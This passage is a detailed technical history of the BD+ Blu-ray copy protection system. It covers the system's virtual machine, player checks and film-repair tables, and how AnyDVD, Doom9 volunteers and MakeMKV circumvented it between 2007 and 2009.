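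### The sale to Macrovision

On 19 November 2007, seven weeks after the first BD+ discs went on sale, Macrovision announced that it would buy the technology from Cryptography Research. Macrovision was best known for a system that spoiled copies made on video recorders. Network Computing's *Macrovision Closes Acquisition* (2007) reported the completion of the purchase on 27 November. The purchase included patents, software, and agreements with customers and partners, and some staff moved to Macrovision.

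BetaNews' *Macrovision to acquire Blu-ray's BD+ for $45 million* called BD+ "embattled" and took the terms as a sign that Cryptography Research wanted to leave the business. Rambus gives a more flattering account, saying that the technology's success required much more work on preparing discs and that Cryptography Research preferred to concentrate on research. Both could be true, since renewable protection needs a steady supply of new programs, and writing and testing them for each film is a different business from inventing the system.

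Macrovision bought the technology in 2007 for $45 million in cash plus warrants to buy Macrovision shares, some of which depended on performance milestones, according to HDTV Magazine's *Macrovision to Acquire Blu-ray Disc Security Technology from Cryptography Research Inc* (2007). Macrovision became the main supplier of the technology to studios, while BD+ Technologies remained the licensor of the specification. Macrovision, by then renamed Rovi, sold the business to Irdeto in 2011.

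## How a player runs the disc's program and repairs the film

The BD+ programs that Macrovision took over in November 2007 all ran on the same simple virtual machine. According to BD+ Technologies' *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies receive the specification only after signing a licence and paying for it. Public knowledge of the machine therefore comes from outsiders. Independent Security Evaluators read the drafts in 2005. Programmers later worked out the finished design by studying players and discs, and some wrote software that imitates it. VideoLAN, the organisation behind the VLC media player, distributes one such program as a research project. VideoLAN's *libbdplus* notes that it comes without keys or certificates, and its developers outline a playback in *Welcome to the BD+ library*.

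### The virtual machine

The content code is a long series of instructions, each stored as a 32-bit number. There are 59 kinds of instruction, which do ordinary things such as adding two numbers, comparing them, moving a value to or from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. Independent Security Evaluators likened them to those of MIPS, a family of processors with a small set of simple instructions. Reverse engineers compared the machine to DLX, a very similar design used to teach students how processors work.

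The machine calculates in 32 registers, each holding one 32-bit number. Three special registers hold the address of the next instruction, a count of clock cycles, and the instruction filter.

Its memory is about 4 MB, a modest demand on a player but 32 times the 128 kB that the designers thought sufficient for basic security in 2003. The Blu-ray Disc Association said at a 2006 seminar in Japan that the interpreter took about 100 lines of code and would hardly burden a player, according to a trade report reproduced by marzetta7 (2006) in *BDA Details Blu-Ray Disc Content Protection Technology*. A hundred lines might be enough for the basic instructions, but not for all the services the player must provide to the program.

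The machine masks every address the program uses so that a faulty or hostile program cannot overwrite the rest of the player's memory. Four megabytes is 2^22 bytes, so a valid address fits in 22 bits. Before each memory access, the machine sets all the higher bits to zero with a single AND operation.

If a program tries to write to address 0x00400010, 16 bytes past the end of its memory, masking changes the address to 0x00000010, near the beginning of that memory. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.) The program may corrupt its own memory, but it cannot reach the player's other software this way.

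### The instruction filter

A tool called a disassembler can usually turn an ordinary program back into a readable list of instructions. The instruction filter is meant to prevent this. Before executing an instruction, the machine XORs the 32-bit word in memory with the filter's current value. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they are the same.

If the word on the disc is 0x8C2F0010 and the filter is 0x0F0F0F0F, the result is:

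0x8C2F0010 XOR 0x0F0F0F0F = 0x83200F1F

The machine executes 0x83200F1F. In standard MIPS code, the word on the disc would mean "load four bytes from the address 16 bytes beyond the one in register 1", while the executed word would mean "load one byte from the address 3,871 bytes beyond the one in register 25". BD+ may number its instructions differently from MIPS, but the example shows how a disassembler could produce a list of instructions that looks reasonable and is completely wrong.

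XOR is its own inverse, so the studio's tools can prepare the disguised word by applying the same filter to the intended instruction. This requires knowing only the value the filter will have when the machine reaches that word.

One of the 59 instructions sets a new filter value, and a program can use it as often as its author likes, with values it has just calculated. If the filter never changed, an analyst could cancel it out by XORing any two words on the disc, which would leave the difference between the two real instructions. Because it can change, reading any part of the program requires knowing the filter value at that point, which depends on everything the program did before. The practical way to find that value is to run the program and record each instruction as the machine executes it. This shows only the parts that ran, so running the program on one player model may not reveal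 a countermeasure meant for another.

An emulator can apply the filter as a licensed player does, unless the filter value depends on something the emulator reproduces incorrectly. For example, the program could calculate the value from one of the player's secret keys or from a quirk of the player's hardware. An emulator without the right key would calculate the wrong value and from then on execute meaningless instructions.

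### Traps, events and slots

The instructions can only calculate and move data around in the machine's memory. When the content code needs something else, it places the details in memory and executes a special instruction, TRAP. The player's own software then carries out the request and returns a result. The reverse engineers sorted the traps into seven groups:

| Group | What the player does for the content code |
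|---|---|
| Event handling | Takes back control when the program has dealt with an event; receives the repair table |
| Cryptography | Encrypts and decrypts with AES; signs messages with the player's private key; supplies random numbers; calculates hashes, which are short fingerprints of data |
| Arithmetic | Helps with calculations on very long numbers; XORs blocks of data |
| Memory | Moves, searches and fills blocks of the machine's memory |
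| Slots | Finds, reads and writes long-term storage |
| Device access | Describes the player; reads parts of its memory; checks the disc; loads more content code; exchanges data with the disc's interactive features; runs native code |
| Debugging | Writes messages to a log |

Some of these traps exist only for speed. For example, the content code could move a block of memory itself, but the player does it faster. Independent Security Evaluators noted that much of the interface involved no secrets, because an emulator without any keys could perform the same functions. This let manufacturers concentrate on securing the rest, but it also made an emulator easier to write.

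Events are notices from the player to the program. The player writes the details into a small area of the machine's memory and runs the program until it finishes responding. The reverse engineers found five events, which cover the loading of a disc, the start of a title, messages from the interactive features, shutdown, and a calculation that the player requests during playback. The program has to respond quickly so that the viewer is not kept waiting in the middle of a film.

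The 2005 draft had more of both, with 26 traps and nine events. Its events included notices of disc reads and writes and an "idle" event for every frame shown, and one of its traps opened an internet connection. None of these is on the reverse engineers' list. Most likely, the designers removed or combined some functions before BD+ Technologies released updated specifications in 2007, although the reverse engineers may also have missed functions that no disc was using. They give a total of 25 traps, but their usual list has only 22.

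The content code's memory is lost between discs, so the player also provides a small permanent store divided into slots. *Welcome to the BD+ library* describes 500 slots of 256 bytes each, or 128,000 bytes in all. A program can claim an empty slot or look for one that an earlier program wrote. It might use a slot to store the viewer's preferences or a list of films that counterfeiters have copied exactly. If someone later inserted one of those films, its program could find the title on the list and block playback. Independent Security Evaluators warned that this should be an extreme measure because it would also disable genuine copies.

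To stop other programs from misusing a slot, its creator can tie it to a particular piece of code. The player then allows access only if that code runs next. The studio that created a slot can therefore let other studios' discs use it, but only for operations it has chosen.

The Blu-ray Disc Association said at its 2006 seminar that the player returns to its previous state after the disc is ejected. This is true of the machine's main memory, but data in the slots remains. On a computer running VideoLAN's library, the slots are an ordinary file, which the owner can delete.

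### How the program checks the player

Because the studio has damaged the film, the program can run any checks the studio wants before it supplies the repairs. This order is central to Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues' 2013 patent on the design, *Reprogrammable security for controlling piracy and enabling interactive content*. The program identifies the player, applies a countermeasure if one is necessary, and only then corrects the film. In one version, the program looks up the player in an online database and downloads the countermeasure. A studio could then respond to an attack after pressing the disc, but only on players with an internet connection.

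When someone inserts a protected disc, the player loads the content code into the virtual machine and sends it the first event. The content code then requests the player's certificate, a digital document that contains the player's public key and a signature from the licensing authority. The authority creates this signature with its private RSA key, and anyone can check it with the corresponding public key. The content code contains a copy of the authority's public key, sometimes disguised.

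An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e. To check a signature s, the program raises it to the power e, divides by n and keeps the remainder. If the signature is genuine, the remainder matches a value calculated from the certificate.

Suppose the key is unrealistically small, with n = 3233 and e = 17, and the value from the certificate is 65. The authority's signature would be 588, because 588^17 leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 3233. The authority can calculate 588 from 65 because it knows the private key. With a real key, which is hundreds of digits long, nobody else can feasibly do so.

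An impostor can copy a valid certificate from a genuine player, so the content code also gives the player a random message to sign with its private key. The player signs it using ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves, and the content code checks the signature with the public key from the certificate. Only a player with the matching private key can sign a new message correctly, and a signature made for an earlier message will not pass the check.

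Two computers can test each other over a network in much the same way, but the test is weaker when one runs inside the other. The content code gets its random numbers from the player, so an emulator could in principle supply the same numbers every time. The code would then always produce the same message and accept a recorded signature. An attacker who controls the virtual machine can also change its memory to make a failed test pass.

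The program is safer if it uses the player's secrets in its later calculations than if it relies on a yes-or-no test. Kocher and colleagues' patent covers programs that are partly encrypted with a key derived from the player's keys. An attacker cannot skip the decryption, because the rest of the program is unusable without the right key. VideoLAN's library needs six AES player keys, which its users have to find elsewhere.

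Even this shows only that whoever is running the program has a player's keys, and attackers may have extracted them. The content code therefore collects other information about the player. The discovery trap described in the 2005 draft can return:

- the manufacturer, serial number and firmware version;
- a hash of the driver software and its location in memory;
- the player's public key;
- details of any devices connected to the digital outputs.

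A second trap lets the content code read certain parts of the player's memory outside the virtual machine. Manufacturers must give the licensing authority samples of what their players' memory normally contains, so the content code can compare a few bytes, or a hash of a larger area, with the expected contents. If someone has modified the player's software, the result may differ. The manufacturer must choose the readable areas carefully, because the trap could otherwise expose the secret keys.

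An emulator must give the same answers as a real player. To do this, VideoLAN's library needs copies of a real player's replies and memory contents, including its name, version and a map of its software. An emulator with a complete copy of the memory will still pass if the next disc checks a different part of it, but one with only the answers to earlier checks will fail.

The designers also left room for tests that a copy of the memory would not help anyone pass. A virtual machine normally hides the differences between devices, but the draft deliberately left some details to the manufacturers. Each manufacturer could define one reserved instruction, and players could differ in the value of register 0 and in how they handled reads from undefined memory. Programs could also time the player as it encrypted data or looked for a place on the disc. Independent Security Evaluators thought such timings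 could expose a player that misreported its model.

However, if a studio set strict timing limits, its films might not play for paying customers whose disc drives were slow from wear.

The developers of VideoLAN's library report that a program performs thousands of encryption steps, hash calculations, file reads and memory checks to "guess the authenticity of the player". It can only guess because it can gather evidence that it is running on a licensed player but cannot prove it.

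### How the repair table mends the film

Before the factory makes the disc, the studio's tools overwrite small parts of the film with random data. The original bytes go into the content code, encrypted and disguised. If the program accepts the player, it uses these bytes to produce a repair table, which it passes to the player through a trap.

The table has a section for each video file on the disc, and each section consists of segments. Some segments are empty, and the rest list places in the file and the bytes that belong there. According to *Welcome to the BD+ library*, each place has 12 bytes of data, and the whole table is usually 1 to 2 MB.

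A studio can spoil a film by damaging very little of it. Suppose it damages a 30 GB film in 10,000 places and each repair takes 12 bytes. The repairs come to 120 kB, or four millionths of the film. But if the film lasts two hours and the damage is evenly spread, there is a damaged place every 0.72 seconds. Compressed video stores most frames as changes to other frames, so an error in one frame often affects the following ones until the next complete frame, and the viewer would see faults almost continuously.

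Real tables can hold more repairs than this. If each entry takes 20 bytes, including its position in the file, a table of 1 to 2 MB can hold 50,000 to 100,000 entries.

A pirate cannot realistically guess the missing data. Twelve bytes have 2^96 possible values, or about 8 × 10^28, and the film is damaged in thousands of places. A pirate might hide the damage by reconstructing parts of the picture from neighbouring frames, but the copy would be degraded.

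When the player receives the table, it cannot use it yet because the program has encoded the segments with XOR. The player has to run the program again to obtain the key for each segment. It can then decode the entries and use them as the film plays:

1. The player reads part of the film from the disc and decrypts it with the AACS title key.
2. It looks up the entries for that part in the decoded segment.
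3. At each listed position, it replaces the random bytes with the correct ones.
4. It passes the repaired data to the video decoder.

The player does all of this in memory, and the film on the disc remains damaged. Because AACS and BD+ protect the film separately, someone with the AACS title key but no repair table gets a decrypted film that is full of faults.

The table is decoded in segments, so the program keeps running during playback. A studio could have the program check the player again before supplying the next key, and stop if it found a problem. An attacker who opened the table at the start of playback would find most of it still encoded.

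The player must eventually have every correct byte. If a licensed player or a good emulator runs the program to the end, its user can save the decoded table and use it to repair other copies of the same disc without running the program. Later copying services did this.

### Marks in the repaired film

The table can also add forensic marks. For some places in the film, the program has two or more sets of replacement bytes that all produce an acceptable picture, and it can choose one according to the player's serial number or some other detail it has detected. The designers' 2003 proposal instead relied on different players being able to decode different versions of a frame.

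A place in the film with two choices can record one bit. With 32 such places, a program could record any of about 4.3 billion serial numbers, and it could repeat the pattern throughout the film in case part of the copy was missing.

*About BD+ and SVQ files*, a page by the maker of the commercial ripper MakeMKV, states that the repairs do leave such marks, which describe how the player implements the virtual machine and in some cases identify the individual player by its serial number. The maker of a BD+ ripper is in a good position to know this, but the page gives no examples and no count of the discs that used the marks.

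A pirate who discards the marked repairs leaves the picture damaged in those places. But comparing the tables from two players would reveal at least some of the marks. A program running in an emulator will also mark the film with whatever identity the emulator gives it. If that identity belongs to a real player, the studio may trace the copy to the player whose keys the attacker took rather than to the person who made the copy.

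### Native code and firmware patches

A program in the virtual machine may detect a security fault in the player, but its own instructions cannot repair the firmware because address masking prevents them from reaching that memory. BD+ therefore has a trap that runs native code on the player's own processor. Under the licensing rules, native code is the studios' last resort. It could inspect the hardware more closely than the virtual machine can, or install a firmware patch that replaces the faulty software.

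Native code for one kind of processor will not run on another, so a studio would need a separate version for each affected group of players.

At least one manufacturer built the feature into a player. In the hobbyist forum thread *Just a thought*, marcelru, who owned a Samsung player, asked whether a home-made disc could install software on it. Another member replied with an extract from the firmware of a different Samsung model, the BD-C6900. The extract contains a routine that opens a file called "native.so" in a BD+ directory and looks for a function to run. The member said the player also verified a signature, but that it would not be difficult to replace the public key it used.

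The extract shows that Samsung had written the routine, but not whether any disc used it. In November 2008, Slashdot (2008) quoted a developer from Doom9, a video forum where volunteers were building their own BD+ machine. The developer said a disc could run arbitrary code on a player, but that the group had not seen one do so. No later account identifies a disc that ran native code or patched a player's firmware.

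This does not rule it out, because a program would use native code only on the players it was written for, and someone studying the disc in an emulator of another model might never see it run. But under the licensing procedure, the manufacturer would have had to confirm the hack first, and a patch for a popular player would probably have attracted attention when owners noticed a new firmware version or something went wrong. On the available evidence, studios probably could use native code but did not do so on discs sold to the public.

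Without it, BD+ could still change its checks and repairs from disc to disc, but it could not fix the flaw the attacker had exploited. A compromised player would stay that way until its manufacturer updated it.

### How far the program could reach

Independent Security Evaluators wrote that the virtual machine used "standard sandboxing techniques", meaning that it confined the program so that it could not harm the rest of the player. According to MakeMKV's page, however, the machine "is not sandboxed", and the content code has complete access to the player's hardware.

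The two remarks are about different parts of the system. The evaluators' remark is about the machine's 59 instructions, and address masking does prevent these from reaching outside the machine's memory. MakeMKV's is about traps, which let the program read parts of the player's memory, communicate with BD-J (the disc's Java features), and run native code, which the masking does not restrict.

"Complete access" somewhat overstates what the ordinary traps allow. The memory-reading trap covers only the areas the manufacturer makes available, and the Samsung firmware checked a signature before running native code. But once native code is running, only the player's operating system can restrict it, and a simple player might impose few restrictions. The virtual machine contained faulty programs, but it gave owners much less protection from a studio that used everything BD+ allowed.

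According to MakeMKV's page, it is technically possible, though very unlikely, for such a studio to use a BD+ program on a player connected to a home network to search the shared files on every computer in the house and send a report to a remote server. The reverse engineers' list has no trap for opening a network connection, so the program would presumably have to do this through BD-J or native code. There is no evidence that any studio tried it.

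The features that hid the program from pirates also left owners with no good way to check what it did with the serial number or the contents of the player's memory. Owners could not turn the program off and still watch the film properly. Protection against misuse depended mainly on the licence agreements and on the studios' concern for their reputation.

Outsiders were a separate danger because they had no such agreements to honour. Independent Security Evaluators expected manufacturers to make most of their security mistakes in the parts of BD+ that the specification left to them. A similar problem later appeared in Blu-ray's Java features. NCC Group's *abusing blu ray players part 1 sandbox escapes* describes how a disc could attack CyberLink's PowerDVD through Java functions that CyberLink had added, some of which called native code outside the control of Java's security system.

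The researcher, Stephen Tomkinson, also gained full control of a network-connected player by exploiting weaknesses its manufacturer had introduced. Slashdot's *Blu-Ray Players Hackable Via Malicious Discs* reported in February 2015 that he then put both attacks on one disc, with code to detect which kind of player it was in. Neither attack used BD+, but they show that a disc could take over a player if the manufacturer had made a mistake in the software around the sandbox. BD+ added more of this software that manufacturers had to get right, including a routine for running code from a disc directly on the player's processor.

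## November 2007 to December 2008: the first circumventions

SlySoft, a software company in Antigua, sold AnyDVD HD, a Windows program that removed the encryption from HD DVD and Blu-ray discs so that other software could read them. In autumn 2007 its head of development, James Wong, said the company had already found a way to crack BD+ and was fine-tuning it, according to CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*. At the end of October AnyDVD HD could still only warn users that a disc had BD+.

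### A copy with BD+ still in place

On 7 November, 36 days after the first BD+ discs went on sale, SlySoft released a test version of AnyDVD that could copy them. Engadget's *SlySoft's latest AnyDVD beta cracks BD+* (2007) described the release as the end of BD+. According to SlySoft's release notes, which VideoHelp forum member ntscuser reposted, users could copy every BD+ title then available and watch the films on a PC with AnyDVD and one specific build of the PowerDVD player.

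This method left BD+ in place. AnyDVD removed the AACS encryption and copied the rest of the disc, including the content code and the damaged film. PowerDVD then ran the content code from the copy. Because PowerDVD was a licensed player, it passed the code's checks and repaired the film in memory, as it would have with the original disc.

The trick worked because the first BD+ programs did not check whether AACS was present. Such a check would have easily identified a copy, since the original discs had both AACS and BD+. Kerrison (2008), in *BD+ copy misprotection broken by Slysoft*, blamed a bug that made PowerDVD less strict than it should have been. Both explanations can be true, because a check by either the disc or the player would have stopped the copy from playing.

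BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* guessed that AnyDVD was acting in place of the virtual machine. That would not explain why the copies needed PowerDVD, let alone a particular build of it. SlySoft's changelog, preserved in VideoHelp's *Complete Version history / Release notes / Changelog / What's New for AnyDVD HD*, shows that on 15 November the company had to add a workaround for a newer build, and that it had tested the workaround only with that build.

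Other software could not play or convert the copies because the film in them was still damaged. SlySoft passed on reports that copies burned to disc worked on the PlayStation 3 and on standalone players, but other accounts contradict this. BetaNews found users on SlySoft's forum who had trouble copying five films, which it said made up most of the BD+ titles on sale.

BD+ was designed so that a studio could close a gap like this without changing any players. The studio could add the missing check to the programs on its next discs, and later BD+ programs did check for AACS.

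### Fox's denial

At a Blu-ray press conference in January 2008, Warner answered "no" when asked whether BD+ had influenced its decision to drop HD DVD. A Fox employee then told Engadget that nobody had compromised BD+ (*BD+ has not been compromised, yet*, 2008).

High-definition copies of Fox films were nevertheless circulating online. Engadget said they came from Europe, where other companies released some of Fox's films on HD DVD, protected only by AACS. Other accounts attribute this explanation to the Fox employee.

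Fox's denial was correct in a narrow sense. BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* (2008) later called SlySoft's November claim "technically untrue", but acknowledged that copies would play under certain conditions. Yet even if BD+ was intact on the American disc, it could not protect a film that was also sold in Europe without it. Someone who wanted to put the film online needed only one source and would choose the release with the weakest protection.

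### March 2008: AnyDVD removes BD+

SlySoft released AnyDVD HD 6.4.0.0 on 19 March 2008. It removed BD+ and produced a repaired film, which users could keep on a hard disk and play without a licensed player, using whatever software they liked. In the changelog, SlySoft described the feature as improving "compatibility with titles released by Twentieth Century Fox". In its announcement, reproduced in CDRLabs' *SlySoft adds BD+ support to AnyDVD HD* (2008), the company mocked the ten-year forecast that Richard Doherty had made eight months earlier.

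SlySoft released its program less than six months after the first BD+ discs went on sale, and may have needed only about half that time to crack the protection. A commenter on Slashdot's *Blu-ray BD+ Cracked* (2008) noted that SlySoft said it had held the program back for three months, until the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD was over. The company had an interest in making its work look quick, so this may be an exaggeration. If it is true, the time before a public tool appeared overstates how long BD+ went uncracked, because it includes SlySoft's delay.

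According to Slashdot's summary of the press release, the new version could back up any Blu-ray title on the market. The claim was already wrong on the day it appeared. *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* (Bender, 2008) reported on 19 March that Fox's newest disc, *Hitman*, was still fully protected. Users had also seen picture errors in *Robocop*, and the region lock on *Sunshine* was still in place.

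SlySoft had written its own version of the virtual machine. Another Slashdot commenter explained that this emulator handled only the functions that existing discs used, and that *Hitman* probably failed because its program used others. On 26 March, a week after its announcement, SlySoft released a test version that could handle *Hitman*. It also corrected small faults that had affected one or two frames per film on BD+ discs. A few wrong or missing entries in a repair table of thousands could easily produce such faults.

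### Which disc had the first revised code?

*Hitman* is the earliest disc known to have revised BD+ code. SlySoft described the disc's code as a "new version of BD+" in March 2008, and Bender had already suggested that Fox was moving to a new generation of protection. According to some accounts, Fox first revised its code for *Jumper*, in May 2008, and SlySoft took several months to defeat it, but the changelog contradicts both claims.

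The date for *Jumper* is also wrong. *Fox Announces Jumper for Blu-ray* (Dreuth, 2008) and Widescreen Review's *Jumper* (2008) both give its release date as 10 June. SlySoft added support for it on 17 June. The changelog names *Jumper* only as an example, so another disc may have carried the same code in May, which would explain the earlier date.

SlySoft answered two more revisions before the end of October:

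| Discs with revised code | First AnyDVD version to support them | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *Hitman* | 26 March 2008 | At least a week |
| *Jumper* and possibly others | 17 June 2008 | A week for *Jumper* |
| Unnamed "recent releases" | 25 July 2008 | Unknown |
| Unnamed discs | 22 October 2008 | Unknown |

SlySoft had good reason to exaggerate how many discs its program could handle, but its changelog is more reliable on dates, because customers would have noticed a false release date. A first version did not always work on every disc. In August, for example, SlySoft fixed a fault with discs that had more than one protected title, such as the third season of *Prison Break*.

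These rounds counted against the prediction by Independent Security Evaluators that attackers would have to start again with each new film. SlySoft kept the emulator and added whatever the new program required. If the commenter was right about *Hitman*, this approach also left studios with fewer options each time. Once the emulator could handle all the machine's instructions and traps, a new program could not defeat it by using an unfamiliar one and would have to test for finer details, such as the contents of a particular player's memory.

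Fox released *Jumper* on DVD the same day as on Blu-ray. DVDs were already easy to copy, so even a week's delay from BD+ mainly affected high-definition copies.

### The Doom9 project

Kerrison had predicted in March that free alternatives to SlySoft's program might appear within a few months. On 24 August 2008, members of the Doom9 forum began publicly discussing how to handle BD+. They worked out the machine's instructions and traps and wrote an emulator of their own. A leading contributor, who used the name Oopho2ei, claimed not to be a professional programmer. According to Slashdot's *Doom9 Researchers Break BD+* (2008), someone from SlySoft posted a hint early in the discussion, then stopped for fear of being fired.

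In late October, about nine weeks after they started, the volunteers repaired their first film with open-source tools. By 2 November, people could play BD+ discs from before May 2008 with open-source software alone. This cut-off is a further sign that Fox made a significant change to its code around the time of *Jumper*, though it was not the first change.

Slashdot readers disagreed about whether this meant BD+ was broken. One called the headline an exaggeration, because the work was unfinished and existing discs contained checks that could stop an emulator. Another answered that the emulator already worked perfectly on many discs and that the volunteers could deal with new tricks as they appeared. This reader expected new films to be playable on Linux within a week or two of release.

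For most people the immediate effect was small. TechRadar's *Blu-ray copy protection crack hits net* said that the tools were useful only to those with a deep understanding of programming, and that few people wanted to copy such expensive discs or store such large files. In the longer term, unlike with AnyDVD, anyone could study the code and continue the work, so it did not depend on one company's survival. This mattered when SlySoft, the maker of AnyDVD, closed in 2016.

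Working in the open also helped Macrovision, which by then supplied BD+ to the studios, because the company could read the same discussion and see what the emulator lacked. SlySoft kept its methods secret, so Macrovision would have had to reverse-engineer AnyDVD to learn as much about it.

### Why an emulator works

The content code can check a player only through the values the player returns. When the code requests the player's certificate, a signature or part of the player's memory, the answer arrives as numbers in the virtual machine's memory. The result of a timing test also reaches the code as a number.

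Suppose s(t) is the complete state of the virtual machine after t steps, including its memory, its registers and the instruction filter. Suppose r(t) is anything the player supplies at that step, such as the answer to a trap. The next state depends only on these two things:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), r(t))

F stands for the rules of the machine, which every licensed player must follow for the discs to play. A few details of these rules differ between models, and an emulator has to copy those from the player it imitates.

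If the emulator starts in the same state as that player and supplies the same answers, its state will be the same after the first step, and therefore after every later one. The program will then produce the same repair table. No program can detect any difference between the two in these circumstances, however well its author has disguised it.

If the emulator returns the wrong result for a check on a new disc, the attackers can run the disc on a licensed player, record the player's result and make the emulator return the same one. A Doom9 developer quoted on Slashdot said that this made all the checks "useless" as long as the group had access to a working licensed player.

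To produce signatures, an emulator has to repeat the same random message every time or use the player's private key. Manufacturers can protect that key with white-box cryptography, which mixes the key into the code that uses it so that someone watching the code run cannot extract it. The developer's answer was that attackers could copy the whole disguised routine, with the key still inside, and have the emulator use it to produce signatures without understanding how it worked.

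All of this depends on observing a licensed player as it runs, which is much easier with a PC program than with the chips in a standalone player. IamTheRealMike, a Slashdot contributor, suggested that a studio could write content code that rejected every PC player. Anyone who wanted to record a player's responses would then have to take apart hardware. If a tenth of viewers used PCs, the studio would lose about a tenth of its sales, so the ban would make sense only if it prevented a larger loss from piracy.

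Another reader replied that the attackers could run the program in their emulator, find the test that identified a PC player and change its result. This would get past a simple check of the player's name. It would be less useful against a program that also requested data found only in a hardware player, because the attackers would have to obtain that data. IamTheRealMike doubted that studios would ban PC players, since they must have known the risk when they allowed them.

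Attackers may still take a long time to work out why an emulator has failed a new test and find the right answer. Debian's copy of the documentation for VideoLAN's later BD+ library warns that the library will never be complete and will always need updates for new discs.

### The code of November 2008

Soon after the Doom9 volunteers repaired their first film, the studios began releasing discs that neither the volunteers nor SlySoft could handle. Doom9's *News Archive* (2008) dates these discs to the end of October or the start of November and calls them a "temporary victory" for Macrovision. SlySoft warned that it might need a few months to respond.

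On 12 November SlySoft released a test version of AnyDVD with a new error code for discs whose BD+ the program could not yet remove. By the end of the month, the company had changed AnyDVD to disable itself when it detected one of these discs. In December SlySoft was also still fixing problems with older BD+ code, including on the Hong Kong and European editions of *Horton Hears a Who*.

BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008) reported that the new programs also kept some users from playing their legitimate discs. Macrovision had apparently chosen not to disable players that read copied discs, so the failures probably came from faults in the programs or players rather than deliberate countermeasures.

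SlySoft responded with AnyDVD HD 6.5.0.2, dated 28 December in the changelog and reported by BetaNews the next day. The company announced that it could decrypt "all commercial Blu-ray releases" and attributed this to "incredible magic", without explaining what the new content code checked or how AnyDVD passed. As in March, the claim was premature. SlySoft released another version on each of the next three days, and did not say until 31 December that all the remaining discs should work, including *Meet Dave* and the second *X-Files* film.

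The earliest of these discs had therefore resisted SlySoft for about eight weeks. IamTheRealMike (2009), in *BD+ Resealed Once Again*, noted that this roughly matched SlySoft's own worst-case estimate. The open-source tools were further behind. At the end of December they could handle discs only up to about October, so the forecast of a week or two had already proved wrong.

This substantial delay was BD+'s best result so far. Independent Security Evaluators had thought that even a few weeks would be valuable, and these weeks included the Christmas shopping season. The new programs also ran on most players already in people's homes. But SlySoft defeated the whole group of delayed discs within four days of one another. Once it had solved the new code on some of them, the others evidently took little extra work.

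The attackers could also correct their mistakes much faster than the studios. A Slashdot reader had pointed out in March that a studio has to test each new BD+ program extensively on existing players. SlySoft could release a version that worked on only some discs, wait for complaints and publish a better one the next day.

Even so, the cost of repeated revisions led SlySoft to change its pricing. AnyDVD HD had typically cost €79 with free updates for life. After 31 December, SlySoft replaced lifetime updates for new customers with an annual subscription, which BetaNews expected would pay for the continuing work on BD+. Macrovision's new programs gave customers a reason to keep paying for updates.

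## 2009–2013: a separate program for each disc and the services that answered it

SlySoft cleared its backlog of locked discs in the last four days of 2008, evidently because those discs shared most of their code. Over the following months, the studios stopped reusing code from disc to disc. IamTheRealMike reported on Slashdot in July 2009 that every Blu-ray master now carried its own content code. A master is the original from which a factory presses one edition of a film, so anyone copying a film could have to work separately on its American and Japanese editions.

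Independent Security Evaluators had expected studios to pay for separate programs only after a widespread break, and that is roughly what happened. Macrovision probably had tools that generated many variants of one design, rather than writing each program by hand. That would explain why SlySoft usually needed only days to deal with each variant.

### Log files from customers

When AnyDVD could not remove the protection from a new disc, the user uploaded a log file to SlySoft. The company then added support for that edition to the next version of AnyDVD, usually within a few days. It needed a log for every new film and every region.

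SlySoft did not publish what it looked for in these logs. Its emulator could already run the machine's instructions, so it probably lacked the right response to a check that no earlier disc had made, such as a request for a different part of the player's memory.

According to IamTheRealMike, the separate programs began soon after SlySoft's success at the turn of the year. The release notes kept by VideoHelp suggest that the log-file service began later. They list new BD+ support in mid-January and then none for two months. Users found the next revision on 13 February, on the film *Australia*. SlySoft released a version that could copy it 34 days later, on 19 March, along with *The Robe* and *South Pacific*. On 25 March it added more information to AnyDVD's log files, which it had started to depend on.

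Between 19 March and 11 June, SlySoft released 20 versions whose notes mention BD+ support, or about one every four days. Some notes repeat work from earlier test versions, so there were fewer than 20 separate advances. BetaNews' *Another round of AnyDVD improvements cracks more BD+ discs* (2009) called the updates a monthly affair, perhaps because it counted only the finished versions. It also observed that breaking the protection was becoming a viable business and that publishers had to work faster as a result.

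Slashdot readers disagreed about where this would lead. One thought the people behind BD+ had found a clever approach, because they could make attackers study each new disc separately, much as antivirus companies study each new virus, though any single disc would eventually be cracked. Another expected the emulator to improve until new programs no longer broke it. A third replied that this was a big assumption and had not happened so far.

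The evidence from the spring of 2009 fits neither forecast very well. SlySoft had to do some work for almost every disc, but a few days on one edition was much less than the eight weeks it had needed for the programs of November 2008, and customers were collecting the data for it.

### Nineteen films that nobody could copy

Some discs took much longer. After the update of 19 March, AnyDVD still could not handle *Slumdog Millionaire*, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, *Marley & Me* or the *X-Men* trilogy. On 10 April BetaNews described the number of locked discs as small but growing, and named the North American edition of *The Wrestler* as one of them.

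A new set of programs then stopped SlySoft altogether. By 1 July, according to IamTheRealMike, there were 19 films that no tool could decrypt. The volunteers from the Doom9 forum had never circumvented the previous winter's programs, and their project had stalled.

IamTheRealMike noted that the new programs appeared around the time Paramount joined Fox in licensing BD+. Three months later, at least one regular buyer of Blu-ray discs still believed that only Fox releases used BD+ and that Paramount might follow.

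SlySoft's release notes show the same interruption. The notes for the three versions after the 11 June release contain nothing about BD+. On 6 July SlySoft added support for "some" new protections and gave the Japanese and Hong Kong editions of *Quantum of Solace* as examples. It dropped the word "some" from the notes on 17 July, when it published the first of six releases in eight days. Most of the 19 films probably became copyable during those eight days, although SlySoft never published a list.

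If so, the new programs had gone unbroken for about five weeks after SlySoft's last success in June. Any of the 19 that were already locked in the spring had gone unbroken for longer.

AnyDVD also had to run these programs in a reasonable time. In September SlySoft announced a "dramatic speedup" for some BD+ discs, so its emulator had presumably been slow on them. In December SlySoft added a warning for cases in which AnyDVD might not have removed BD+ correctly. The company had been less cautious in 2008, when it twice promised support for every disc on sale.

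### MakeMKV's two kinds of key file

In October 2009 a second tool, MakeMKV, added support for BD+ in version 1.4.8. The program converts discs into ordinary video files and, unlike AnyDVD, also runs on Mac and Linux. Earlier that year its developer had told users in the forum thread *BD+ Feature unsupported* that few discs used BD+ and that support was coming. A user advised that the best method until then was to run AnyDVD first.

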